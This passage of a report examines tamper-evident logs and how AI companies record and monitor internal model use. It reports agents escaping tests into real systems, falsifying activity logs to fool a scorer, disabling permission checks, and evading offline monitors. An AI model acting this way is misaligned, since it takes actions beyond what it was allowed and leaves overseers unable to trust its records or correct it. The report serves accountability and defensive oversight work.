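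At best, the method identifies an agent, not the person who instructed it. It works only if someone set up the keys beforehand, and nobody has yet tested it against an opponent who tries to erase the signal. The same researchers developed the scanner, Aegis and this method, and they say independent replication would strengthen their case.

### When people cannot read the record

All of this assumes that a person can understand the log. In *Suspicious Minds*, published by Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that companies should not give up the ability to scrutinise their systems for greater capability. The article followed a summer in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all got into other organisations' systems. One of Anthropic's agents also submitted a false tip to a real police department.

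When an agent does something harmful after a harmless request, the cause might be a misunderstanding, a line in the standing instruction, planted text or a goal the agent formed itself. The request and the action look the same in all four cases. Today's models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these notes may show which cause was responsible. If nobody can read them, a principal who gave a bad order can blame the agent, and a principal who gave no such order may be unable to prove it.

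*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains why models write such notes. A model can do only so much in one pass of computation, so it writes down a partial result and uses it as input for the next. The notes are useful to a monitor because they are part of the work, not just a commentary on it. In September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood, said that if the report was true, this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far.

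Messages between agents can become obscure without any change in architecture. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) retells a Guardian story about agents that the company Emergence placed in simulated towns. Within days the agents were using phrases that nobody had taught them. One phrase, "the ledger remembers", appeared more than 5,000 times as a warning that others would consult the record. Much of the surrounding conversation baffled the people who read it. This is weak evidence about agents at work in a company, since the towns were an open-ended experiment and the account is second-hand. But it shows how a log could contain the exact text of an instruction and an auditor could still be unable to understand it. A company could reduce the risk by requiring agents to delegate in plain language, with fixed fields for the task, its limits and the deadline.

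Readable reasoning is no guarantee either. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call monitoring it an opportunity that may prove fragile, and accept that some misbehaviour will go undetected. The OpenAI incident is evidence of both the opportunity and its fragility. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its monitor of written reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. He also reports that the agents tampered with their records because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found successful fakery, all of it small in scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, but could not rule out that it had missed better attempts.

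Henry would rather examine a model's computations than rely on what it writes about itself. Nobody appears to have done this with the main model in this incident, and OpenAI told the investigators that even its own researchers could no longer query it. The tools for this may not have been good enough either. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting as agents over long stretches of reasoning.

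## How can a log be built so that later changes show?

Anyone with administrator rights can edit an ordinary log file. The executive who had an agent write 5,000 training examples in which a model defers to his office could have the log entry changed to a request for 5,000 polite emails, and the file would look normal. A company can restrict who may edit the file, but whoever controls those restrictions can still get around them. Engineers therefore settle for a weaker guarantee, which is that other people can tell if the owner changes an entry.

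### Chaining the entries together

The basic tool is a hash function. A common one, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into a 32-byte hash. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

Storing a hash beside each entry would achieve little, because whoever changes the entry can change its hash as well. In a hash chain, each hash also covers the one before it:

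hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. The first hash covers entry 1. The second covers the first hash and entry 2, and therefore both entries. The eighth hash is 32 bytes long and covers all eight entries and their order.

Suppose the executive's request is entry 3 and he has it reworded. The new text doesn't match h₃. If he replaces h₃ as well, h₄ no longer matches, because it was computed from the old h₃. But he can recompute every hash from h₃ to h₈, which takes a computer far less than a second, and all the hashes in the altered log will then match.

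An owner who rewrites the log can be caught only if someone else holds an earlier hash. If an outside auditor copied down h₅ on Friday and the log gives a different h₅ on Monday, she knows that somebody changed, removed or reordered something in the first five entries, even if she has never read them. She can't tell which entry changed or what it used to contain unless somebody kept a copy of the entries. Her h₅ doesn't cover entries 6 to 8, so the owner can rewrite or remove those undetected until somebody copies a later hash.

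### Throwing away the key

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) considers a machine that an attacker might take over at any moment and that only occasionally contacts a trusted one. One of its examples is an electronic wallet that connects to a bank's computer.

Their log combines a hash chain with a secret key that changes after every entry. The logging machine uses key Aⱼ to compute an authentication code for entry j, then replaces the key with its hash, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases the old one. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so an attacker who breaks in after entry 100 finds key 101 but cannot work out the first 100 keys. The attacker can delete old entries but can't forge replacements. The trusted machine holds the first key and can derive all the others from it, so it will detect the damage the next time the two machines connect.

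Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that their scheme cannot stop an attacker from deleting entries, because no cryptography can. Preventing deletion takes a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They also acknowledged that an attacker who takes over the machine can make it write anything from then on. If a fast, reliable link to the trusted machine is always available, it is simpler to send every entry there at once. Most AI companies' servers have such links, so an AI company could stream its log to a second custodian as people type.

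The scheme suits an honest owner who is worried about intruders. If one company owns both machines, whoever controls the trusted one has the first key and can forge the entire log. Someone outside the company would have to hold that key to prevent the company from forging the log.

### Proving one entry without showing the rest

A hash chain is also slow to check, because an auditor has to work through every entry recorded after an instruction to confirm that it belongs to the chain. Crosby and Wallach (2009) calculated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that for a log of 80 million events this would take an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes.

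They used a Merkle tree instead, which combines hashes in pairs like the rounds of a knockout tournament. With eight entries it looks like this:

| Level | Hashes | Entries that each hash covers |
|---|---|---|
| Root | r = H(c₁ ‖ c₂) | 8 |
| Third | c₁ = H(b₁ ‖ b₂), c₂ = H(b₃ ‖ b₄) | 4 |
| Second | b₁ = H(a₁ ‖ a₂), b₂ = H(a₃ ‖ a₄), b₃ = H(a₅ ‖ a₆), b₄ = H(a₇ ‖ a₈) | 2 |
| First | a₁ to a₈, the hashes of entries 1 to 8 | 1 |

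Suppose the auditor already has the root, r, and wants proof that entry 3 is in the log. The owner gives her the entry and the hashes a₄, b₁ and c₂. She then does four calculations.

1. She hashes entry 3, which gives a₃.
2. She joins a₃ to a₄ and hashes them, which gives b₂.
3. She joins b₁ to b₂ and hashes them, which gives c₁.
4. She joins c₁ to c₂ and hashes them. The result should be r.

If an auditor combines the hash of entry 3 with the other hashes supplied to her and gets the log's recorded root hash, then entry 3 was in the log, in third place, when somebody computed that root. She can check this without seeing any of the other seven entries.

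If the executive changes one word of entry 3, a₃ changes, and so do b₂, c₁ and r. To keep the old root, he would need a different input with the same hash at one of these steps, and nobody knows how to find one. Working systems also put different markers in front of entries and pairs of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. A log of 2²⁰ entries (slightly more than a million) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A billion entries would need 30. In Crosby and Wallach's log of 80 million events, the proof for a random event averaged 3,100 bytes, compared with the 800 megabytes for a chain. Their proofs were larger than the hash count alone implies, partly because each hash carried extra labels for searching. On one core of an ordinary computer of the time, their program added 1,750 events a second,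 with digital signatures taking up 83 per cent of the work.

The labels help an auditor detect when the log's owner leaves entries out of an answer without altering the log itself. For example, an auditor might ask for every request that senior executives made in March, and the owner might hand over all but one. In Crosby and Wallach's design, each entry can carry a label such as "executive", and each hash higher up records whether any entry below it has that label. The owner returns the matching entries along with the hashes of the branches he left out, and the auditor checks that each of those branches is marked as having no match. The root hash covers these marks, so the owner cannot alter one undetected. But someone has to choose the labels when setting up the log, and a search will miss any request entered under the wrong label.

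### Telling growth from rewriting

The owner regularly publishes a signed checkpoint with the current root and the number of entries. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone can check with the matching public key, so the owner cannot later deny having issued the checkpoint.

Every new entry changes the root, so Monday's will differ from Friday's even if everybody is honest. To show that the log has only grown, the owner supplies a consistency proof. Suppose it had six entries on Friday and has eight on Monday. In the notation of the table, the two roots are:

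r₆ = H(c₁ ‖ b₃)

r₈ = H(c₁ ‖ H(b₃ ‖ b₄))

The owner sends the auditor c₁, b₃ and b₄. She checks that the first two produce Friday's root and that all three produce Monday's. If they do, the first six entries are the same in both versions of the log. If somebody had changed entry 3 over the weekend, the new c₁ would not produce Friday's root and the old c₁ would not produce Monday's. Crosby and Wallach's proofs of this kind ranged from 1,200 to 2,500 bytes as the gap between the two versions rose from about two events to two million.

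Checkpoints also help show when entries were added. The time in an entry is only what a clock showed or what somebody typed. But if an auditor has a checkpoint from noon with 4,000 entries and one from one o'clock with 4,300, entry 4,120 must have been added in that hour. If an executive writes an approval in June and dates it March, it will appear among the June entries.

### Two logs for two audiences

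An owner can pass all these tests and still cheat by keeping two logs. He shows his safety team a version with the real entry 3 and shows a regulator one with the polite emails. Each version grows only by adding entries at the end, and each has signed checkpoints and valid proofs. The safety team and the regulator will find nothing wrong until they compare checkpoints and see different roots for the same number of entries. Both checkpoints carry the owner's signature, so he can't claim that someone else forged one.

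A witness, an independent party that keeps the log's checkpoints, makes this comparison routine. It accepts a new checkpoint only with proof that it extends the last one. Witnesses see hashes, not instructions, so a university or even a rival company could serve as a witness without learning any secrets. For the same reason, witnesses cannot tell whether an instruction was improper.

Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. In their design, whoever adds an entry gets a signed checkpoint and immediately passes it to the auditors, who share the checkpoints they receive with each other. Alternatively, the log's owner can publish checkpoints somewhere everyone sees the same thing, such as a newspaper. Crosby and Wallach suggest that accounting firms could run such checks on their corporate clients' logs.

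With several witnesses, the owner has to corrupt more people. Suppose there are five witnesses, and readers accept only checkpoints that at least four of them have signed. Any two groups of four share at least three members, so the owner needs at least three dishonest witnesses to get readers to accept two conflicting versions of the log. But if two witnesses go offline, no new checkpoint can get the four signatures it needs.

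Organisations can also keep evidence of each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey had machines enter each other's latest hashes in their own logs. In *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement*, Maniatis and Baker (2002) described a way to link the histories of services that do not trust each other. If three AI companies exchanged hashes every day, none of them could later rewrite its March log without contradicting the hashes the other two had recorded.

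Auditors may save effort by checking only a random sample of checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach note that an owner who tampers regularly will almost certainly be caught. If auditors check one checkpoint in ten, tampering 20 times has about a 12 per cent chance of going undetected (0.9²⁰). But a plotter may need to tamper only once, which has a 90 per cent chance of going undetected. For an instruction log, it is worth checking every checkpoint, since each check uses a few kilobytes.

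### The log that caught Symantec

The biggest working example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the web. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate from a certification authority, a company the browser is set up to trust. In 2011 hackers broke into a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. That attack prompted the creation of Certificate Transparency, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Several independent organisations now run logs of issued certificates. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed proof that it is in at least two logs, and website owners can search the logs for certificates they didn't request.

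In September 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com that it had neither requested nor authorised. A brand belonging to Symantec, then a large certification authority, had issued it. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) report in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google found the certificate in the logs, where Chrome had required certificates of that class to be recorded since January. The certificate was valid for one day and came from an internal test at Symantec, and Google had no reason to think that any users were at risk.

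The more serious discovery was that Symantec didn't know how many certificates it had wrongly issued. Its report disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, writes that Google found several more using only the logs and a few minutes' work. Symantec then looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. The logs had allowed an outsider to correct the company's account before anyone knew of any harm.

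Google also had the power to act. It required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016 and to undergo an outside audit that would check, among other things, whether its internal audit log was reasonably protected from tampering. In January 2017, a post to a public newsgroup pointed out a separate batch of questionable certificates. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) does not say that the logs exposed these certificates, but it treats the two incidents as part of a pattern. Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security problems at those organisations. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* records that Chrome withdrew its trust in stages. Symantec announced that it would sell its certificate business.

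Problems recorded in a public log can still go unnoticed. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that helps devices find websites. Cloudflare runs a transparency log and a monitor that warns customers about such certificates. But the monitor did not raise alerts for numeric addresses, and Cloudflare had not switched on alerts for all its own domains because there were too many to review. Outsiders noticed the certificates in September 2025, and Cloudflare's staff misfiled the first two reports. The company found no evidence of abuse, but it called the detection lucky because most software that uses the service does not require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have left these out of the logs.

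Much of this would carry over to instructions given to an AI system, but two things would be harder. First, a model will normally carry out an instruction whether or not it is logged, while most browsers reject unlogged certificates. A company could fix this by having its servers refuse any instruction without a signed receipt from the log. Second, it would be harder to find people to read the log. Google had a strong motive to look for certificates issued in its name, and the logs were public. A company's internal instructions are confidential, so the people they might harm cannot search for them, and somebody has to appoint readers instead.

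### Recorders for AI agents

Two projects in 2026 applied these methods to agents. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that people who own a computer are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what AI agents do on it. Zhang's program, PunkGo, checks each action an agent submits against the agent's permissions and adds it to a Merkle tree. A typical action took between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds, and the program handled about 400 a second. Proofs were 448 bytes long in a log of 10,000 entries.

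In one test, Zhang bypassed the program and altered a stored entry directly, and the check against the original root failed. The design assumes that the program and the hardware are trustworthy, so it offers no defence against someone with full administrator rights, who could stop the program, edit the database and rebuild the tree. This is reasonable for a person who wants protection from their own agents, but an AI company's leadership is in the position of the administrator. PunkGo also keeps no permanent record of actions it rejects because the agent lacks permission, and someone reviewing an instruction log for insider abuse would want to see those failed attempts. The program also slows down as the log grows, because it reloads all its hashes for each new entry. Zhang had to abandon a test with 100,000 entries, though the problem looks fixable.

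*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for cases where the operator itself may want to alter past entries. The recorder chains the entries, groups them into Merkle trees of 100, and publishes each tree's root on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain and that serves as a witness. To test it, the researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events in ten places for each kind of attack. The table shows how often their checks detected the changes.

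| Attack | Hash chain only | Chain and Merkle trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Change the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show a second version | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes only at the last entry, which has no later hash to check it against. The first two columns overstate how well the simpler designs detect changes, because the attacker in these tests altered entries without recomputing the hashes that followed. A careful owner would recompute them, and neither design would then detect the change unless an outsider held an earlier root.

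These protections add very little expense or computing time, so neither is a good reason to keep a log that the owner can silently edit. Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Sealing each batch of 100 events and signing its root took about 30 milliseconds more. Publishing the roots would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. For a company whose agents take a million actions a day, this would add $23 a day on the cheap network and five or six minutes of computing time. Most of the tests used artificial workloads, but the pattern held for 38 events from real coding agents.

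An AI company may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say its advantage is for parties who never agreed on a neutral intermediary, such as two firms in a dispute over their agents' actions. They accept that an ordinary transparency log may be cheaper and simpler if the auditor is known in advance. Either way, only a hash of the log is public. If the operator destroys the entries and nobody has a copy, the hash proves that a log existed but not what was in it. An operator can also delay publishing the next hash and rewrite anything recorded since the last one, so somebody has to check that the hashes are published on time.

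The recorder encrypts each entry with a separate key, so an operator can decrypt three entries out of a thousand for an investigator without exposing the rest. The chain holds only hashes, which also affects how a company can erase personal data from a log that nobody is supposed to alter.

### Signing the traffic and checking the weights

These designs protect an entry only once it is in the log. A prompt or reply passes between many machines before it is logged, and if somebody alters it on the way, the log may preserve text that the person never typed or the model never wrote. Anthropic (2026) reported on 19 October, in an update to its safety roadmap, that it now signs all its internal token traffic, meaning the pieces of text that go into and out of its models. A machine that receives the text can check the signature and detect any change since the sender signed it.

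The signatures have exposed one fault so far, which Anthropic describes as extremely rare and benign. This shows that the checks are running and can catch a real discrepancy that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. It doesn't show how well they would work against an attacker, who might steal a signing key or change the text before the machine signs it. Signing also can't replace a log, because if somebody deletes a message together with its signature, nothing is left to show that either existed.

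In the same update, Anthropic announced a prototype of inference verification, which checks that an output came from a stated set of model weights. The prototype runs on the systems that serve Anthropic's models in production. The threat, as Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) explains, is that sophisticated attackers might one day get into the company's systems and modify a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve their own goals. Anthropic dropped the original name, "provable inference", because it suggested only one of several ways to reach high confidence.

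The model version in an instruction log is only a label. If an executive swapped in altered weights for an afternoon and left the label alone, the log would name the wrong model, and inference verification could show the mismatch. It could also help with Filan's objection to storing a copy of the weights outside the company, that whoever holds the copy needs to know it matches the model in use. For that purpose, outsiders would have to be able to run the check themselves, or at least confirm its results, whereas the prototype is Anthropic's check on its own systems.

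A match proves only that the weights are the stated ones. If somebody planted a secret loyalty during training, the stated weights already contain it, and the model will pass every time. The check would also miss a change to a standing instruction, such as the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt, because such a change does not require altering the weights.

### What the mathematics cannot show

A valid proof shows that an entry has not changed since a certain checkpoint, but not that the entry was true. When the executive told the agent that his training data was for a continuity plan, the log recorded his explanation exactly, and it would do the same for a lie. In a message that Travis H. quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey warned that logs like his work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes an entry.

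With agents, even the description of the action may be false. In Zhang's system, the agent runs a command itself and then reports what it did. PunkGo checks that the report has the right fields but not that the events took place. Zhang compares this with Certificate Transparency, whose logs show that an authority issued a certificate but not whether it should have. The record still helps in a dispute, because the agent or the authority cannot later change its account. However, the agents in the OpenAI incident falsified their activity logs as they worked, and a hash chain would have preserved the false entries.

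A proof also cannot show that the log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues say explicitly that completeness is not one of their goals. If an action bypasses their recorder, there is no entry, no broken link and nothing for a witness to notice. The labelled searches can prove that the owner held back no matching entry from the log, but not that every instruction reached it. If a leader uses an unlogged copy of the model, every proof in the log will still be valid.

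Special hardware could narrow this gap. Some processors can produce a signed statement of exactly which program they are running. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, using such a processor to run the gateway through which agents act. An outsider could then confirm that the gateway was running the published version with the recorder switched on. This would not cover actions that bypass the gateway, and somebody might steal the key that signs the statements.

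A company could also compare the log with a figure from another source, such as its servers' count of the tokens they produced. If the servers produced 10 billion tokens in a day and the logged conversations account for 9.6 billion, a reviewer knows that 400 million tokens are missing from the log, but not who requested them or what they contained. The comparison is useful only if the person who could leave conversations out of the log cannot also change the servers' count.

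## What do AI companies record of their own staff's use, and what have they found?

Each company decides how much of its staff's use of its models to log, how much of the log anyone reads, and how much to tell the public about either. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, examines what companies disclose about reviewing stored transcripts. The researchers knew of only two companies that had published anything about it, Anthropic and OpenAI.

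Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may well keep logs of their own staff's use and read them, but GovAI knew of no public account of this. xAI has published prompts for Grok, but these are standing instructions for a public product and don't show what xAI's employees ask its models to do.

OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that its employees have independently flagged. As GovAI points out, this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases, because a monitor that flagged only those cases would also get a perfect score.

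### What Anthropic reads

Anthropic has disclosed much more, partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. Its pilot risk report (Anthropic, 2025) listed automatic offline monitoring of its staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent. By 14 August 2026, when it published its second full Risk Report, it had two monitors, both Claude models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description at length. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, also gives the rates in the table.

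| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | The model's output only | 100% |
| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | The model's output only | 5% |
| Possibly consequential actions by the most common coding agents | Instructions and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Instructions and output | 0.2% |
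| All other traffic | Instructions and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

Anthropic's monitor with the widest coverage reads only what the model wrote, not the instruction. That output includes reasoning that often restates the request but may leave out the wording that matters. A second monitor reads both the instruction and the model's output. It checks everything the first one flags and a sample of the rest, and ai.rud.is reports that about half of the text from agents reaches it at some point. Anthropic logs more than it monitors, including most of the non-coding use that it excludes from monitoring.

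Software then filters out common false alarms and summarises the rest. Anthropic's AI control researchers, who work on keeping models in check even if the models are untrustworthy, read roughly 50 agent runs a week and escalate the worrying ones.

Anthropic acknowledges that the monitors miss some agent use in ways an AI could predict, and that there are simple ways to switch them off. It gives the details only in an unredacted version, to keep them out of search engines and training data. This is a sensible precaution against a model that learns from the web, but less useful against an employee who helped set up the monitoring. A staff member of METR, an outside research organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Mowshowitz first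 took this as good news, then decided it was not.

One incident in the August report involved an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led this agent to start others with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't check this because the session wasn't logged. It says that newer controls would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping their permission checks.

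At the time of the report, monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use on sensitive clusters. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. It also reported that the company was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

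### Watching the model and watching the person

Anthropic designed these monitors to catch an AI that misbehaves. They check whether it deceives the user, severely violates what the user intended, sabotages the task, or tries to escape monitoring. They also check for anything that weakens Anthropic's security or the safety of its models.

Several of these signs appear only when an agent acts against its user. Suppose the executive from the earlier example tells an agent to write training examples that favour his office, and it does so well. The agent has not deceived him, departed from his intentions or sabotaged its task. A monitor could still flag the work, because its list of dangers includes poisoning the training data of future models. But it would have to recognise that the examples are poison even though the executive has called them a continuity plan.

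Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic excludes steps in which the model uses no tools, on the theory that such steps cannot do damage. Excluding them may be a tolerable risk if the concern is a rogue agent, but it is a worse one if the concern is a person, because the model can give advice without using tools. Forethought's imaginary leader could have got his entire plan to seize power this way.

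Anthropic deliberately focuses on the model. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, defined sabotage as something an AI model does autonomously with the access it has been given. In August the company rated the risk from "engineered" misalignment, which somebody causes on purpose, as low, and its main analysis covered only misalignment that emerges by itself. Mowshowitz guesses that this is right but doesn't find it obvious. A secret loyalty planted by an insider would be engineered, so the main analysis leaves out the scenario that Forethought worries about most.

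Most of the controls on people that Anthropic has published protect the model's weights. ai.rud.is lists ten, including approval by two people for access to the weights, physical security keys, and central monitoring for unusual activity. These can show that an employee tried to copy a model, but they are not designed to judge what an employee with ordinary access asks it to do. They are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. Anthropic leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope and says that no frontier developer could currently stop such attackers. Yet Mowshowitz reports on thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic recommends that the industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

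Anthropic's plan for central records would combine the two kinds of monitoring. By 1 January 2027, it aims to have "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" and to have AI search them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". It wants to be sure that nobody, including its own staff, has manipulated the training of its models. Anthropic kept the 2027 goal when it revised its roadmap in October, and no other developer is known to have set a public deadline for anything similar.

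The public version of the goal does not define "critical", so a conversation between an executive and a model might not count. It also does not specify who would receive a flag about a senior executive. Flags now go to researchers, who are employees and might have to report their own boss. The goal's heading commits Anthropic only to "moving toward" this state, so the company could meet the goal in January with records that are still incomplete.

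In a related check, Anthropic reviewed a representative sample of the data and rewards it uses late in training, to see whether they matched its published constitution. The review found nothing that existing checks had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely, and a recent repeat found nothing either. Such a sample can show that a problem isn't widespread, but it can miss a small amount of data, which may be all a plotter needs. If the executive hid his 5,000 examples among 100 million and reviewers drew 10,000 at random, they would have about a 39 per cent chance of drawing at least one of his, and they would still have to see what was wrong with it.

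### Eleven months without a flag

AI companies pay large numbers of contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers. Their chats count as a developer's internal use, although the contractors work for other firms. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors had about 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models while the filters against biological weapons were off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the details from the August report.

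The cause was one setting, which Anthropic intended for internal use only. It stopped the filters on the contractors' platforms from blocking dangerous requests and from recording which requests they would have flagged. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, and many of these firms could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Anthropic thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

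Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had typed during the period and flag harmful biological content.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 |
| Red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad answers as a test | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |
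| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 conversations in the last group and a random 30 from the red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either good or bad purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it believes that serious help with a weapon would take weeks of sustained questions.

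That conclusion is plausible, but the 30 transcripts are a small part of the evidence for it. If 19 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real misuse under cover of a test, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in five. Anthropic also thought an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job. According to The Next Web, staff read none of the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams. Skipping them was a reasonable way to save time in a search aimed at outside contractors, but a search for abuse by insiders would have had to start with them.

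Of the five links described earlier, reading was the one that failed. The company had captured a nearly complete record of what people had asked, but for eleven months no flag from it reached a reviewer. In its February report, written while the gap was open, the company did not consider the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and thinks it more likely that other such gaps remain undiscovered.

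Two simple precautions might have exposed the fault early. The first is to log each change of settings as an instruction, with an owner and a reason, as Ojewale and colleagues propose. A reviewer could then have asked why a setting for internal use applied to 50,000 outsiders. The second is to treat a count of zero flags as a warning. Sonnet 5's flags work out at about 109 a month, so even a much less sensitive filter should have recorded something from so many people, and months of zeros probably meant that the counter was broken.

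A single switch also shouldn't control both blocking and recording. There are good reasons to turn off a filter, such as letting a red team test the model without it. But recording matters most for the requests of people who can get dangerous answers.

A second incident on the same platforms did involve people breaking the rules. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, the restricted Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off the access within 90 minutes. It then used the logs to reconstruct what the contractors had done, but nobody had checked them before the tip.

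### A false sentence in the instructions

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had got into the systems of real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Those six runs made up three incidents.

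The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the machines were online, because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other.

In one exercise, the made-up company had a name that matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional target, so it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose passwords Claude then used to get further in. In the third, an unreleased model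 scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it had identified the target as real.

The transcripts exposed the human error because they held the exact text of the instructions. They showed that Claude had orders to attack and a false description of its surroundings, and that nobody had told it which systems were off limits. With only a record of the model's actions, the incidents would have looked like unprovoked attacks. To explain the misunderstanding between the two companies, an investigator would also need their emails, their contract and the settings of the machines.

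Anthropic also found the three incidents late. The earliest dated from April, yet Anthropic found all three within two days of starting to look. The two victims it had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed anything. In its August update, Anthropic admitted that its monitoring had overlooked evaluations. It had watched some high-risk tests live, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

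A simple program might have caught the problem in April by comparing the instructions with the log of actions. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but the log showed connections to public addresses. Neither record is alarming alone, because many agents use the internet and many tests forbid it. Together they show that either the instructions were wrong or the model had escaped, and someone should have investigated in either case.

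Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). The model then no longer has to guess what to do when a description proves false. The change also helps auditors, because a description in a log contains no rule they can check the model's conduct against.

Both people and the model were at fault, and Anthropic used the log to establish the people's fault much faster than the model's. Even with a full transcript, it took more than a month to decide how far the model was to blame. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September it said that Claude's statements had not justified such strong claims about what Claude believed. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from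 points in the middle of the transcript, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

The first search was also incomplete. An AI agent had chosen which transcripts to examine, and it overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident from about seven months earlier, in January. The office of US Representative Casar had complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three incidents were the only ones, or which period and models the 141,006 runs covered.

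Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts. Software first picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude read those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is fairly strong evidence that no similar break-in remains in those transcripts, provided that Claude judged them well. That is open to some doubt, because when Anthropic tested its new offline monitors on the incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to classify the incident as a simulation. New monitors that watch live and block actions caught such behaviour reliably.

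### How much can reviewers catch?

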